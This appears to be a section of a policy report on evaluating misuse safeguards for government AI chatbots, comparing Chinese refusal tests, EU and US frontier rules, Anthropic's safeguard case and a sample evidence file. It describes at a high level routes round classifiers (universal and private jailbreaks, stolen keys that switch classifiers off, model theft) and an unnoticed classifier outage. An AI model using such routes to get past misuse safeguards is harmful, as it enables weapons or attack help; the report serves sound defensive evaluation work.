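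A provider that writes its own questions can take advantage of this. Suppose the first bank contains 480 requests that any model would refuse and 20 difficult ones about weapons. A service that answers all 20 still refuses 96% of the bank. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, most of them unrelated to weapons or attacks, and a single overall percentage gives an insult the same weight as help with a chemical weapon. Separate thresholds for the most dangerous categories would fix much of this problem.

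CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says on its translation page for *Cybersecurity Technology* that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Rapid replacement also makes test results go out of date. If a provider replaces a model in May, a score from March is little evidence of how the new model behaves, unless somebody runs the test again.

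Even so, a numerical test has practical advantages. Two officials who read the same description of a filter may disagree about whether it is adequate, but they can agree on whether a service gave 12 wrong answers or 20, and they can repeat the test. Japan could adopt this part of the Chinese approach without China's list of forbidden subjects, much of which is political.

### What large developers must write

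The companies that build the most capable models also have to write documents for regulators. In the European Union, they can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that these developers must always assess: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will measure and limit each risk and what level it considers acceptable. Before it puts a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a model report with its test results, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model.

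Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still fulfil the AI Act duties that it helps them meet. The Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

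None of these rules sets a required score for refusals. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the regulator mainly checks whether they have assessed the risks and followed their own frameworks. This lets developers update their tests as attacks change, which a fixed set of 500 questions would not. But it also gives them a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one.

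The American laws also focus on very large disasters. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bomb in Las Vegas, whose maker consulted ChatGPT, injured seven other people. A developer could comply with SB 53 without writing anything about how its model answers someone planning an attack the size of the one in Las Vegas. DS-920 is weaker in most respects, but its requirement 16 at least covers ordinary terrorism.

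A buyer who wants evidence on every subject in the Japanese wording therefore has to combine several documents. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists the company's main documents.

| Anthropic document | Purpose | Weapons and attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Compliance Framework | Meets SB 53 and other legal requirements | Cyber offence and CBRN |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Sets the company's voluntary safety policy | Chemical and biological weapons |
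| System cards | Report test results for each new family of models | Varies |
| Risk Reports | Assess the overall risk from all its models every three to six months | Chemical and biological weapons in the first report |

The framework covers the widest range of weapons, but it describes how Anthropic assesses and limits risks, not how well a particular system performed. System cards contain results, and they are good evidence about a model but weaker evidence about a product built on it, because they describe the developer's model under the developer's test conditions. OpenAI, for example, ran the main tests for GPT-6 Astra's card with the outside safeguards switched off. Another company may also sell the same model with different filters or forget to turn on a fallback.

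### The safeguard case

A developer can write a safeguard case, a structured argument that its safeguards are good enough against a particular kind of misuse. The case can address whether the safeguards will withstand someone who invents new attacks, which a list of test questions can't settle. Engineers have long written similar arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants. A useful case contains a claim, a description of the assumed attacker, the evidence, and a list of changes that would make the developer review its conclusion.

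In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans how it will reassess them after release, and explains why all of this is sufficient, in roughly that order. AI 800-1, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, is similar but starts earlier. It recommends that before building a model, developers anticipate how people could misuse it. It also recommends that they manage the risk of model theft.

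Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a detailed case that the contribution of the company's models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons on the grounds that access to materials limits those more than knowledge does. A buyer therefore couldn't use this case as evidence about those weapons or about cyberattacks.

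The assumed attacker is the novice described in Anthropic's 2025 report, who works alone or in a small group. The company's main concern was that such a person would use a universal jailbreak that anyone could find through an internet search. It also listed seven other routes, including buying a private jailbreak, stealing a trusted customer's access key and stealing the model itself. It withheld one of the seven for public safety. The list is useful because each route calls for different evidence. For example, evidence that a classifier resists every jailbreak does not show that the company can stop someone from using a stolen key that turns the classifier off.

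One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users exempt from the classifiers. A few hundred other people were also exempt, as were users of a government version that runs on secret networks. Anthropic vetted the organisations and watched for leaked keys, and in November 2025 it began granting large organisations' exemptions to individual employees instead of the whole company. It judged misuse of an exemption unlikely but not implausible. Readers have to take most of this on trust because Anthropic withheld some details of the vetting.

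The evidence on how much the models could help an attacker was partly out of date. In Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial, people who used the older Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with a margin of 13 points either way. People with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the score of the internet group, which works out as:

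2.8 × 25% = 70%

Opus 4's average was below the threshold, but the margin of error extended to 76%, so the trial couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It didn't repeat the trial with the newer Opus 4.6 because it had already decided to apply those safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but the company admits that it leaves the size of the danger uncertain.

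For evidence about the safeguards themselves, Anthropic relied mainly on its search for jailbreaks. More than 100 people a month took part in its bounty programme, which paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Contractors also searched hidden parts of the internet. Since May 2025, the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers. It had learned of some privately and fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. It conceded that its contractors might have found nothing in private spaces because they couldn't get into them.

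This is better evidence than Anthropic's earlier forecast that an effective public jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. In a 90-day project, that could mean 9 to 18 days of access, plenty of time for a novice to get dozens of answers. The case is much stronger if public jailbreaks are as rare as Anthropic has observed.

A safeguard case also needs a date, because safeguards change. In 2025 Anthropic described slower checks on finished conversations as a possible way to detect jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 it had given these checks a lower priority, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. A buyer relying on the older document would have counted on a safeguard the company no longer emphasised.

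Anthropic said it would review its conclusion if, among other things, its view of the likely attackers changed, keys leaked, or effective jailbreaks became public. It also regularly sent identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. This was the right kind of test, but it missed the contractor traffic on which the classifiers had already been off for about nine months. A footnote in the report described classifier outages as worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available and predicted that they would be rare.

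The argument assumed that the classifiers were running, but nobody had checked that they were running everywhere. The UK principles and the NIST draft can prompt a developer to think about such assumptions, but a well-organised document can still omit one. Independent reviewers are more likely to notice the omission, particularly if they can read the passages withheld from the public and run their own tests. Anthropic's Risk Reports are now subject to outside review.

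### An evidence file for requirement 16

A supplier to a Japanese ministry could provide much better evidence than a diagram without having to write a hundred-page risk report. Suppose the agriculture ministry wants a chatbot that answers farmers' questions online and by telephone, and the supplier builds it on a large developer's model. Farmers will ask about pesticides, fertiliser and animal diseases, so many of their legitimate questions will resemble dangerous ones. The chatbot will also reply without an official checking each answer. In one of DS-920's examples, that alone made an automatic email system high-risk.

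The file could have six parts, and the ministry could check each of them.

| Part | What the supplier provides | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Names and dates of the model, filters and standing instructions | Compare them with the system it is using |
| Mechanism | Where the system can refuse or block, and which company runs each safeguard | Ask what happens if one of them fails |
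| Harmful requests | Results for cyberattacks, terrorism and CBRN separately | Add some questions of its own |
| Harmless requests | Results for real questions from farmers | Choose the questions from its own helpline |
| Known limits | Attacks, languages and uses that the supplier didn't test | Decide whether to restrict the system |
| Retest | The same results after each major update | Delay the update if they get worse |

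The version comes first because the other parts describe only that version. Requirement 8 of the checklist covers the model's version number, but the filters and instructions need dates too. If the supplier adjusts a filter so that it no longer blocks questions about fertiliser, the system's behaviour changes without a new model version number.

The description of the mechanism should state who is responsible for each part. The developer may run classifiers on its own servers, while the supplier adds a filter and instructions that limit the chatbot to farming. If the supplier later switches to a cheaper model from another developer, the classifiers may disappear while the supplier's own filter still works. The description should also cover every route to the model, including the telephone line. Speech recognition can mistranscribe a word and make a dangerous request look harmless, or the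 reverse, so the supplier should run some of the tests by voice.

The results need more care than the rest of the file. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the supplier writes 200 harmful requests for each of the three subjects and takes 600 harmless questions from the ministry's existing helpline. People read every answer that an automated grader flags and a sample of the rest. Six months later, the developer releases a major update, and the supplier repeats the tests.

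| Result | Original version | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers about cyberattacks, out of 200 | 12 | 3 |
| Harmful answers about terrorism, out of 200 | 4 | 14 |
| Harmful answers about CBRN, out of 200 | 2 | 1 |
| All harmful answers, out of 600 | 18 (3%) | 18 (3%) |
| Farmers' questions refused or blocked, out of 600 | 24 (4%) | 54 (9%) |

After the update, the system is much better on cyberattacks but worse on terrorism, where failures rose from 2% to 7%, a larger change than chance would usually produce. It also refuses more than twice as many farmers as before. The overall rate of harmful answers is unchanged, so a supplier that reported only this rate could truthfully write that the update had not affected safety. Under China's thresholds, the original version would pass both tests, while the updated one would pass only the first.

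DS-920 sets no limit, so the ministry has to decide what is acceptable. It could write separate limits into the contract, such as at most 3% harmful answers on any one subject and at most 5% of farmers' questions refused. The original version would then fail because it gave harmful answers to 6% of the cyberattack questions. A chatbot for farmers has no reason to answer such questions, so the supplier could probably fix this with a stricter filter on hacking and turn away very few legitimate users. The limit for CBRN might have to be lower than 3%, since one detailed answer about a chemical weapon could do more harm than a dozen poor ones about hacking. But with only 200 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% even after a perfect score.

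The supplier shouldn't put the harmful questions in its bid, because many people may read it. It could submit the totals and let a few authorised officials read the questions and answers at its office. The officials would also learn whether the questions are any good, since even an excellent score proves very little if the supplier has tested its system only with requests like "how do I build a bomb?"

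Bidders will be most tempted to leave out the known limits. In this example, the supplier might write that it tested only single messages, used no expert attackers, and tried only Japanese and English. The ministry can use each admission to decide what to do next. If many farm workers speak Vietnamese, it can pay for tests in Vietnamese. It can also ask for the developer's red-team results, including how many hours the testers spent and what access they had. A ministry should give credit for such admissions, because otherwise bidders will leave them out.

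Requirement 13 covers the retest, since it deals with the risks of major updates. DS-920 also tells the officials who run a system to check it after a major update or large-scale additional training, before users receive the changes. A contract should go further and require a retest after any significant change to the filters or instructions. For example, Anthropic's August revision of its biology classifier greatly changed what Fable 5 would answer, even though there was no new version of the model. Small changes may need only a shorter test, because a supplier that has to repeat the full test after every adjustment may stop making useful adjustments.

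If the retest goes badly, the ministry will want to keep the original version while the supplier fixes the problem. This may not be possible, because developers retire old models and the supplier can't keep one running by itself. The contract should state how long the old version will remain available and what happens after that. For a farmers' chatbot, the safest temporary arrangement might be to answer only from the ministry's published leaflets and send all other questions to a person on the helpline.
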